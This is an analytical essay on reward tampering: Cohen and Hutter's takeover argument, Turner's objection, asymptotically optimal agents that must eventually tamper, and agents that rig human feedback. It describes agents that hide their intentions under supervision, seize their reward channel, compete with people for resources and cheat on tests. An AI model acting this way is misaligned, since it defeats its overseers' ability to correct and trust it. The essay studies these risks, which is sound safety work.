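The bottom row shows how much the horizon matters. With the other numbers unchanged, the test is worth running when the probability of the camera hypothesis exceeds roughly 1.5 divided by the number of steps left. That is about 0.015 for 100 steps and about 1.5 in a million for a million steps. An agent with a long enough future should therefore test even a hypothesis it considers very unlikely, as long as the test sacrifices little reward. By contrast, Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent shouldn't bother testing if it cares only about its next five rewards and one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than its rival.

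The row for honest work at 0.95 also implies that an agent stops investigating once its reward is high enough. An agent that has taped up its paper and gets a reward of 1 per step can't find a higher one, so it has little reason to find out whether the camera, the wire or a memory cell is the ultimate source. Cohen makes a similar point about an agent that might tinker with its own computer. Once its rewards are nearly certain, anything it has never done before could spoil them.

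### Whether the agent would consider the camera hypothesis

The calculation depends on the agent thinking of the camera hypothesis and not dismissing it. Cohen and his co-authors assume that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its reward at least as well as a person does. Cohen's example for Hear This Idea is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few plays of each game to guess what earns reward and test its guesses. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen says that if people can think of a way that actions might lead to reward, we should expect a very advanced agent to notice it too.

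Trained agents sometimes fail to do this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway. "Collect the coin" and "go to the end" fit the same training rewards, just as the box and camera hypotheses do, and the agent settled on one without testing which was right.

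When asked about a similar game with a star, Cohen replied that a rational agent would try whichever goal seemed more plausible and then correct itself, and that an agent too closed-minded to do this would be less capable. He also noted that the agents in some of these experiments may no longer see any reward after training, in which case they can't correct themselves. This is a fair defence of the argument for agents that keep receiving rewards, but the test with the paper would produce no result for an agent that stops receiving them.

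An agent may also consider the camera hypothesis but give it almost no weight. Cohen accepts that a program that only plays chess would do this. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning is much simpler than one that includes a planet, a computer that simulates a chess game, and a reward that depends on the result the computer reports. The program also has no obvious way to test the more complex hypothesis through chess moves.

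A common way to favor simpler hypotheses is to halve a hypothesis's prior weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. A camera hypothesis three bits longer than the box hypothesis then has a probability of about 0.11, close to the figure in the illustration. If it were twenty bits longer, its probability would be just under one in a million, and the test wouldn't be worth running even with a million steps left. For a robot that works among cameras and computers, the difference in length is probably small, because its model of the world has to include such devices anyway, and specifying that one of them supplies its reward takes few extra bits.

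One of the interviewers at Hear This Idea suggested that designers could teach the agent to reject the camera hypothesis by holding false numbers in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that they don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some signal for "this doesn't count", such as a button. The agent could then believe that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button, which fits all the data. This amended hypothesis is a little more complicated than the original, and Cohen thought it worth studying whether designers could add enough such complications that the agent would never consider it.

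### Whether the agent would test, and what it could do next

Cohen and his co-authors also assume that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Not every agent has to satisfy this assumption, and Cohen has designed one that doesn't, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do. This seems right, since a planner that ignored the value of information would also be bad at finding lost keys or debugging a program.

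The next assumption is that the agent loses little reward by running the test. In the box-pushing world of *MONA*, for instance, each step reduces the agent's reward by only 0.01, so blocking the camera has little effect on the total. In an office, the main risk may be the owner's reaction. With the numbers above, a chance of about 5.5% that the owner sees the paper and permanently switches the agent off after the test is enough to cancel the entire benefit. Supervision can therefore deter a test that would otherwise be worth running.

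A short horizon also removes the incentive to experiment. Cohen told Hear This Idea that an experiment takes up too much of the time that matters to an agent interested only in its next few rewards. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) relies on a short horizon in its design for an agent that shares a sealed room with its operator and maximises reward only until the operator leaves. The agent can affect the outside world only after it has received its rewards, so it gains nothing from doing so.

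The remaining two assumptions concern what happens after the test. The first is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions could probably gain enough power to secure its reward against everyone. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat less capable opponents who tried to stop it. The experiment with the paper requires neither assumption, but both matter for the much larger conclusion that such an agent would threaten human survival.

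That conclusion depends on the agent wanting to keep the false reading in place. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, and would end up competing with people for all available energy. Suppose an asteroid defence would raise the agent's chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If the agent receives one point of reward per second and would otherwise receive none, the defence increases its expected total by about 28 million points. An agent that cares only about reward would therefore build it.

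Cohen also doubts that other AI systems could guard against such an agent. If the guards are reward maximisers too, the agent can offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. If the agent seizes its reward before it can defend it, its owner will soon switch it off, so it would do better to wait. One can accept the argument for the test and still doubt that an agent could win the conflict over its reward that follows.

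### Turner's objection

An extra 0.4 reward per step benefits only an agent that wants reward, so a robot that wants clean floors gains nothing by learning that a taped-up picture raises its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning is more likely to produce agents like this robot. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, and sees no strong reason to expect training to produce one.

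During training, policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, adjust a neural network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so training has never strengthened a tendency to press it.

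According to Turner, even if the robot learns what the button does, it still has no trained motive to press it and may have a reason not to. Pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, and a robot that wants rubbish in bins can foresee that it would then put less there. It would have the same reason not to press the button if it had learned most other goals. Turner thinks this reasoning also explains why people usually avoid making themselves into addicts.

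Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the most reward, even if that policy seizes the button. But they assume the learner explores far more thoroughly than any real agent could. Turner points out that an agent that tried every action would quickly kill itself. A robot might still hit the button by accident early in training, and training would then make it more likely to hit the button again. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do.

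Both sides agree that AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, would take control of its reward if it could. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and maximises expected reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter point out that one of those hypotheses is that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Because this is true, it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs, and AIXI will take control of the key if it can. Turner denies, however, that real training approaches anything like AIXI. In 2023 Turner also limited the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn from the results of the agent's actions without using a model to predict what other actions would do.

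### Replies to Turner

In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen replies by dropping the word "reward" and asking how an agent learns its goal. An agent that can master unfamiliar video games must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. The score has to reach the agent through some physical channel, so the agent can interfere with it. Cohen adds that a chess program which "just wants to win" and one which "believes reward comes from winning" are the same program described in two ways. Under either description, something must have biased the program very strongly against the alternative.

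This reply is strongest against the assumption that an agent's goal is fixed before it starts work, as with the rubbish robot. It doesn't show that an agent that uses the score as evidence will want the score itself. A student can use marks to learn what a teacher values without wanting to forge them. If none of the training games offered a way to fake the score, an agent that wants to win and an agent that wants a high score would have earned the same rewards, so training would not have favored either.

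Commenters on Turner's essay mainly debated whether training offers such differences. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that a policy of choosing whatever the agent expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour it. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, objected that real agents explore incompletely. Christiano answered that incomplete exploration would lead an agent to the task goal only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Byrnes replied that an agent might come to value the task early on, while completing it was still what earned reward, then understand its own situation and avoid experiences that would make it stop valuing the task.

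Lukas Finnveden argued in the same discussion that Turner's account is plausible if reward and task differ only when the agent seizes complete control of its reward, because the agent may never experience the difference during training. But if they often differ slightly, an agent that thinks about reward gains a small advantage each time. For example, a system trained on human ratings can nearly always do a little better by working out which answer the rater will score highest. Byrnes noted that other features of training, such as regularisation, a pressure towards simpler networks, might outweigh a small advantage. Still, small differences between ratings and real quality seem hard to avoid, so Turner's argument is weaker for agents trained on human judgement than for the robot with its button.

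Turner also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce reward optimisers, because selection favours everything that went along with reward in training. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting high reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly don't aim at it.

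Cohen told Hear This Idea that evolution is a poor guide, because it is slow and learns only from actual events. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A reinforcement learner with a world model can imagine a sperm bank, or a false reading in front of a camera, and train on the imagined result. This weakens the claim that an agent can't be reinforced for something it has never tried. But the model will predict a high reward for the false reading only if it already includes the camera hypothesis, because under the box hypothesis tampering brings no extra reward.

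Recent language models sometimes cheat on tests, for instance by altering the code that checks their work, but this doesn't settle the dispute. Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) includes the opinion that OpenAI's model o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts and wouldn't short-circuit its reward if it could. The same passage warns that models determined to solve the task at any cost could become unsafe for rather similar reasons. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes models that learned in training to exploit a faulty reward function from models that cheat on the task they are given. A model could cheat on a task because it wants its program to pass the tests, without having any view about what its training rewarded.

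### Agents that reinterpret their past rewards

Designers could watch an agent closely during training and stop it whenever it tried to tamper with its reward channel, so that training never reinforced tampering. Bengio and colleagues argue that such an agent could still begin to tamper later if it came to interpret its past rewards differently.

They compare it to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. Once grown and aware of its own strength, the bear realises that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. For an AI system, the equivalent is a location in computer memory. A simple agent may associate reward with doing what people ask. An agent that understands how its training worked may notice that a high number appeared in that location each time it succeeded. If it wants reward and can write to that location, it can expect the maximum reward at every step, even when it has done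 nothing useful.

In this case the agent relies on knowledge instead of an experiment. Its rewards still fit both accounts, but what it has learned about computers and machine learning supports the account based on memory. An agent that read its own training code could become almost certain of the camera hypothesis without touching the camera. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this takes an advanced understanding of computing, but add that AI companies are deliberately developing such research skills.

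They go too far in calling tampering the uniquely correct generalisation from past rewards. It is correct for an agent that wants reward, and they do describe the agent as "reward-motivated", but Turner's rubbish robot could read and fully understand the same training code and go on collecting rubbish. The reinterpretation explains how a reward seeker could change its behaviour without having practised tampering, but not why training would have produced a reward seeker.

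The argument also has to cover agents that no longer receive rewards. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) points out that an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, while an agent that learns continually also changes in response to feedback. Bengio and colleagues reply that a trained agent may go on acting for the rewards it expects, even if they never arrive. Such an agent can't learn from the test with the paper, but it may still want to tape the paper up. In the invented illustration, it would expect 0.6 per step from honest work alone. If it could tape up the paper and keep working, it would expect 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. If it had to stop working and so expected nothing from the box, it would expect only 0.1 and would leave the camera alone.

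Good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of what an agent of this kind wants. Bengio and colleagues expect it to hide its intentions until it has a workable plan for keeping control, because people who noticed the tampering would shut it down. In the illustration, a 5.5% risk of being switched off was enough to make the test not worth running. At that risk, an agent that wanted reward and an agent that wanted a better world would both leave the camera alone, and only the one that wanted reward would reconsider once the risk was gone.

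## Whether an agent that explores everything must end up tampering

Turner's objection relied partly on the claim that real agents don't try every action, because an agent that did would quickly kill itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a version of the claim about self-destruction in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study idealised agents that are certain to perform well eventually in any environment a computer could simulate. Under one assumption, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause its own destruction or lose every real opportunity to do so. The proof uses nothing specific to destruction, so it also applies to tampering with a reward channel, even if the agent has no motive to tamper.

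### What it means to perform well eventually

The guarantee concerns the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of the future rewards the agent can expect if it follows that policy, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, so all rewards after the next 44 steps together carry less than 1% of the weight. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values do too.

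*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards. Let V*(h) be the best value any policy could achieve after a history h, and let V(h) be the value of the agent's own policy.

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V*(h) − V(h) shrinks to zero over time.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero.

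Strong and weak optimality must each hold with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a program could calculate. For example, an agent might have two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another that does so with probability 1/3. A strongly optimal agent must press the better button with a probability that approaches 1. A weakly optimal agent only has to press it on a share of steps that approaches 1, so it can keep making long runs of mistakes if they become rare enough.

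Both standards are lenient about the past, because V* is the best the agent can do from its current situation. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent counts as optimal even if it has walked into a "hell" it can never leave, since no other policy would do better there. Many guarantees in reinforcement learning are stricter and compare the agent with what it could have earned from the start, but even the lenient standard leads to trouble.

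Meeting the standard takes a lot of exploration. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal, using a world in which "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. To be strongly optimal there, the agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", since each would pull its value well below 1/2. But in another world that has looked the same so far, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes that run, so its value stays at or below 1/2 when it could have been at least 3/4.

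Random exploration can avoid this problem. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring, but soon loses almost nothing by it. On average, it explores seven or eight times in its first thousand steps and about 14 times in its first million. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed a randomly exploring agent called Inq and proved it strongly optimal in all computable environments, provided that it doesn't become ever more far-sighted. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length and is more likely to follow those from which it expects to learn more.

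### The try-everything lemma

The proof about destruction starts with a lemma. For any plan that a program could carry out and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out the plan from that situation infinitely many times. The lemma relies on the assumption that the true environment never offers the agent near-maximal reward for ever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption.

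Suppose the cleaning robot's plan is to cover its lens for one step whenever a cloth is within reach. Suppose also that it has done so 40 times and never does so again, although cloths keep turning up. Now imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the real one until the 41st covering, then gives maximal reward forever. The robot never covers its lens a 41st time, so it has the same experiences, and therefore the same value, in both worlds. Its value in the real world stays at least a fixed amount below 1, so the same is true in the second world. But the best possible value there is 1 whenever a cloth is within reach, so the robot isn't asymptotically optimal in that world. The second world is computable, so the guarantee has to cover it. The robot must therefore cover its lens a 41st time and, by the same argument, a 42nd.

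The proof extends to longer plans one step at a time. If the robot carries out the first five moves of a six-move plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one move away from completing the plan, and the argument about the cloth applies to that last move.

The argument works even if the robot finds the second world implausible, because the guarantee has to hold in every computable world. In the earlier calculation with the paper marked 1, by contrast, the test was worth running only if the camera hypothesis was likely enough. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them, as a boy, used to wonder if he could fly by jumping off something high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though not knowing troubled him, whereas a strongly optimal agent in his place would eventually have had to jump.

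Weakly optimal agents must also try everything, but only from situations whose share of all steps does not shrink to zero. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, had already objected that the weak standard demands too much exploration. They note that BayesExp, which meets this standard, has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

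### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise, Cohen and colleagues say the event becomes inaccessible. They prove that, under the No Heaven Assumption, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly optimal agent.

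By the lemma, the agent carries out the relevant plan infinitely often if the event stays accessible. If each attempt succeeds with probability at least ε, the chance that n attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε at 0.01, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts, 0.7% after 500 and 0.004% after 1,000.

The main event the paper considers is the agent's destruction, which Cohen and colleagues regard as an accident of exploration. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer find any way to destroy itself, because an advanced agent in the real world that cannot do so has lost most of its ability to act.

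### Altering the reward channel as the event

The theorem can also be applied to the event "the reward channel is altered", although the paper does not state this result. In that case, the agent either tampers at some point or stops having recurring opportunities to do so.

The theorem defines events in terms of the agent's complete history of actions, observations and rewards. Cohen and colleagues suggest defining destruction by whether a person reading the history would judge that it had occurred. The same method works for a cloth over the lens, since a reader would notice the picture going black just after the robot reached for a cloth. It doesn't work for damage that leaves no trace in the history.

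By itself, the theorem implies only that tampering occurs at least once. The lemma implies that the robot will also keep trying to take the cloth off. But asymptotic optimality concerns observed reward, so if a covered lens yields more observed reward than cleaning, a strongly optimal robot will keep it covered with probability approaching 1. A first trial made by chance or curiosity can thus lead to lasting tampering.

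The No Heaven Assumption could fail in the shower example from Everitt and colleagues, where a short-circuited sensor returns the maximum reward of 1, so a robot that stayed in the shower would keep receiving it. If the robot can get at most 0.95 per step without tampering, its value can approach 1 only if it becomes almost certain to end up in the shower. So either its value stays clear of 1 and the proof applies, or the robot tampers anyway.

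A more serious exception arises if an agent can reach "heaven", where it receives near-maximal reward for ever, without tampering. If the floor could stay spotless for ever, a robot could earn the maximum by cleaning and stop experimenting without violating the guarantee. Designers could also create this exception by promising an agent near-maximal reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues observe that an agent that recognised it could reach heaven could stop exploring, but this would amount to freezing its policy. They add that their results hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even where heaven is available, because these agents try everything regardless.

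*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a newer agent, AIQI, whose value is certain to come within a chosen small distance of the optimum. This guarantee is slightly weaker than strong optimality, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. But AIQI reaches the same result more simply, because it takes random actions at a fixed rate forever. With four actions and a rate of 4%, every action has at least a 1% chance at each step, so every sequence of six actions has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance. AIQI will therefore eventually carry out any six-step way of tampering that remains open.

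### A sensor out of reach

An advanced agent's designers want it to lose access to its reward sensor, although losing the ability to destroy itself would be a bad sign. A chess program that can't reach the computer keeping score satisfies the theorem without tampering. So would a robot whose camera sat in a sealed building that the robot couldn't enter, hack or persuade anyone to open. But the lemma covers every plan a program could carry out, so sealing the building protects the camera only if no such plan would give the robot access.

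In a comment on Cohen's LessWrong post about the paper, *Curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Rohin Shah summarised inaccessible destruction as destruction that is physically impossible, even for the agent itself, to bring about. The formal definition is weaker. It rules out only recurring opportunities for destruction with a fixed minimum chance of success. Suppose the robot's first attempt to tamper with a locked camera has a 1% chance of success, and its owner improves the lock after each failure, halving the chance. The chances add up to 2%, so the robot will probably never succeed, however often it tries.

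The owner has to improve the lock quickly, though. If the robot's chance of success on the nth attempt is 1% divided by n, the camera still counts as inaccessible, but the sum of these chances grows without limit and the robot eventually succeeds with probability 1. It has only about a 13% chance of succeeding within its first million attempts.

The theorem includes no time limit. A robot that tried the cloth on 1% of its steps would make 500 attempts in about 50,000 steps. If it instead tried the cloth with probability 1/t at step t, the expected number of attempts would take roughly 10²¹⁷ steps to reach 500. Both robots would keep trying for ever, but only the first is a practical worry. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this limitation of asymptotic results, writing that "in practise we usually care about more immediate behaviour".

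### A Bayesian agent may stop exploring

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it does as well as possible by its own beliefs, but Laurent Orseau proved that it isn't asymptotically optimal. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that the agent eventually decides its current policy is good enough and the expected payoff doesn't justify more exploration.

In a small example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns probability 0.5 to action 1 giving 0 forever and 0.25 to it giving 1 from step 0, and spreads the other 0.25 over later starting steps. The discount factor is 0.9.

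Always taking action 0 has a value of 0.5. Trying action 1 once at the start, and keeping to it only if it pays, has an expected value of

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

The test is therefore worth running. Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability of "for ever" rises to 102/103. If the agent later considers another test, then even on the most favourable assumption about the remaining possibilities, its value is at most

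(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

That is below 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. A failure at step 9 would have been enough to stop it, by the same calculation. If action 1 starts giving a reward of 1 at step 1,000, the agent still collects only 0.5. It fails the asymptotic standard, even though it is behaving sensibly given its beliefs.

If action 1 were an attempt to tamper with the reward channel, this agent would eventually leave the channel alone. In a comment on Cohen's post, Wei Dai asked why the paper didn't simply recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen replied that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior, the probabilities it starts with, and that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior.

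Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. Suppose the robot assigns about 91% probability to a world in which any departure from cleaning leads to a reward of 0 for ever. A departure is then worth at most about 0.09, so the robot keeps cleaning as long as it expects cleaning to be worth more than 0.1. While it cleans, its observations and rewards would be the same in that world as in the ordinary one, so the 91% never changes and the robot never learns what touching the lens would do.

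A dogmatic prior can tie an agent to any policy that a program could follow, including a useless one or one that starts by covering the lens, so it does not by itself prevent tampering. The earlier argument that AIXI would seize control of its reward therefore also depends on the prior. Designers could use the prior to protect the reward channel only if they could describe in advance, in terms the agent understands, which actions it should avoid.

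### Assuming that every mistake can be undone

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Every mistake is then temporary, so the agent is free to try everything. Cohen and colleagues object that algorithms designed under this assumption disregard catastrophic failure.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives an example in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent with no prior knowledge and nobody to ask can't be sure of doing well, because it can't safely try an action or safely ignore it. Asymptotic optimality avoids this problem by counting an agent that chose wrongly as successful from then on.

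Averages can hide irreversible mistakes too. Suppose each test either triples a robot's future income or wrecks the robot, with equal probability. The average income across a large fleet rises by half with every test. After ten tests it is almost 58 times the original, but only about one robot in 1,024 still works. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when rewards are non-ergodic, the average over infinitely many runs is uninformative about a single long run.

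Some tampering can be undone, such as covering a lens with a cloth, but some can't, such as changing what the owner wants by asking a leading question. Making the environment reversible wouldn't solve the problem. A simulation that restarts after every episode uncovers the lens each time, but the agent keeps what it has learned about covered lenses. Everitt and colleagues prove that Bayesian agents that try to correct for a corrupted reward signal can do almost as badly as possible by the true reward, even in worlds with no traps and many states with high true reward. An agent that can always return to its intended task has no reason to do so if its observed reward is higher where it is.

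### What follows for practical learners

Cohen and colleagues tested three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, in a simulated ten-by-ten grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents were designed to allow for a trap in any cell, but they still explored until they fell into one. Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, did better. The danger can therefore appear quickly when traps are common and a single move is enough to enter one, but the experiment doesn't measure how long an agent would take to discover a complicated way of altering its reward channel.

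Practical learners aren't guaranteed to eventually perform optimally in every computable environment. An epsilon-greedy agent whose random actions become rarer over time can miss events that are rarer still, and many agents stop exploring when training ends. The theorem doesn't imply that such agents will tamper, but it does mean that designers can't have both this guarantee and an agent that leaves an accessible reward channel alone, except where near-maximal reward is available without tampering. More computing power or a better exploration method won't remove that conflict.

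One commenter on Cohen's post objected that people don't explore this exhaustively because they know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen agreed that people can be fairly sure of that but said more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Shah argued that an agent with a good model of the world can take a middle course by exploring where it is unsure of the result but confident that nothing permanently bad will follow, as people do when they try an unfamiliar food they know isn't poisonous.

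Shah's test seems right for many ordinary dangers, and it would keep a robot with a good model away from stairs and deep water. It would protect the reward channel less well. A robot with a good model of cloths and cameras can predict that if it covers the lens for one step, nothing will break and the cloth will come off again, so the test would count this as a safe experiment.

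## Learning a goal from people when asking can change the answer

Asking the owner a question would also pass Shah's test. When the cleaning robot asks whether two marks under the table count as dirt, nothing breaks, and the robot learns something about its job. But if the answer becomes part of the robot's goal, the robot has some control over that goal, because it can choose whom to ask, when, and how to phrase the question. Some answers would make its work much easier than others.

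Designers often avoid this problem by first learning a reward function from people and then training an agent to maximise it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that do both at once, so a person's feedback affects the score the agent is trying to raise. They show that such an agent may steer the feedback, refuse to ask, ask questions it already knows the answers to, or take actions that are worse by every goal it might end up with.

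### A child chooses whom to ask

The running example is a child who can't decide between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, who always names one of the two careers, and adopts that career as its goal. Succeeding as a banker is easier, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Each parent may say "banker" or "doctor", so there are four possible worlds.

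A reward-function learning process is a rule that takes everything the agent has done and observed and returns a probability for each possible reward function. The child's rule gives probability 1 to whichever career the parent names. The rule stays the same throughout the example, but the kind of learning process it produces depends on what the child believes about its parents:

| What the child believes before asking | Learning process |
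|---|---|
| The parents would agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. In the bottom row, asking the mother puts all the weight on the banker reward function, and asking the father puts it all on the doctor one. The child learns nothing from either answer. It chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks the mother because banking pays more.

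The process is unriggable if no policy can change the expected reward function. In the middle row, the average is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child plans to ask. The condition must hold from every point the agent might reach, so the agent can never predict that one course of action will shift its goal in a particular direction.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The reward function must depend only on which world the agent is in, so that actions matter only as a way of finding out. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | world) such that, for every history,

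P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. In the top row, banker is the right goal in the world where both parents say "banker", and asking either of them reveals whether the child lives in that world.

No such probabilities exist for the middle row. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Hearing just one parent's answer leaves this world possible. If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain of banking, so the formula requires P(banker | this world) to be 1. If it asks the father, it becomes certain of medicine, so the formula requires the same probability to be 0. The child's goal in this world therefore depends on whom it asks, even though asking doesn't favour either career on average.

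### Reversing a goal without biasing it

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. In a second example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets a reward of 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which colour it plays for each coin result.

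Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, an agent that plays white gets its reward when white fails to win, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Ignoring draws, an agent that wins 60% of the games it tries to win and loses 99% of those it tries to lose would raise its expected reward from 0.6 to 0.99 by swapping. The test for rigging doesn't detect this because it averages over the coin toss, which hides the connection between the agent's colour and its goal.

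The paper also proves a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected reward function after every history as some uninfluenceable process, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. For the child in the middle row, the matching uninfluenceable process needs some odd goals: 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function in worlds where both parents would say "banker", and half of each function in worlds where they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother averages these two goals and gets exactly the banker function.

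The same theorem applies to the chess agent, so there is an uninfluenceable process under which losing on purpose is optimal. An uninfluenceable process stops an agent from steering its goal, but designers still have to make sure that the facts that determine the goal lead to a sensible one.

### Giving up reward under every goal

A riggable process can make an agent act against all of its possible goals. Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whatever the goal turns out to be. By the banker function, asking the mother yields 9 and asking the father yields 10. By the doctor function, asking the mother yields 0 and asking the father yields 1. Asking the father is better by both functions, but the child asks the mother because it expects 9 by the banker function she would give it and only 1 by the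 doctor function the father would give it.

Armstrong and colleagues say an agent sacrifices reward with certainty when it chooses a policy whose every possible result is worse than every possible result of some other policy, according to every reward function the learning process could select. They prove that an optimal agent never does this if the learning process is unriggable. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if an optimal agent would do this after some relabelling of the rewards. A relabelling replaces the possible reward functions with others but doesn't change how the agent learns.

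The proof constructs the relabelling. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions lead to different expected goals. In the construction, the goal that follows the first action gives a reward of 1 after the first action and 2 after the second. The goal that follows the second action gives −1 and 0. The agent judges each action by the goal that follows it, so it compares 1 with 0 and takes the first action, although the second earns one point more under either goal. A riggable process doesn't always cause this loss, because the outcome also depends on the rewards. But designers who don't yet know what their agent will learn to value can't rely on the rewards being favourable.

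### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues tested the child's problem on a four-by-three grid. A pile of money is one square north of the agent's starting square, a stethoscope is one square south, the father is one square west, and the mother is two squares east. Entering a parent's square counts as asking, and the first answer fixes the goal. Until the agent asks, its goal is half banker and half doctor. Money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward.

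They trained the agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that gradually estimates how much reward each action leads to in each situation, and ran it 1,000 times for each set-up. They compared a standard agent, which acquires its goal by asking, with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. They treated the mother's answer as correct. The best policies score as follows:

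| What the agent knows about the answers | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own goal | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
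| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but its learning rule counts only answers it has received, so it takes four extra turns to ask her. Going straight to the money would have scored higher under both reward functions, so this is a small case of sacrificing reward with certainty.

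In the next row, the agent knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, and asking would leave it with a score of at most 0.7. As long as it doesn't ask, half of its goal is still banking, even though it knows what the answer would be. The money then counts for 5, and the agent scores 4.9 after losing 0.1 for the turn. By the goal that both parents hold, it has wasted a turn and scored −0.1.

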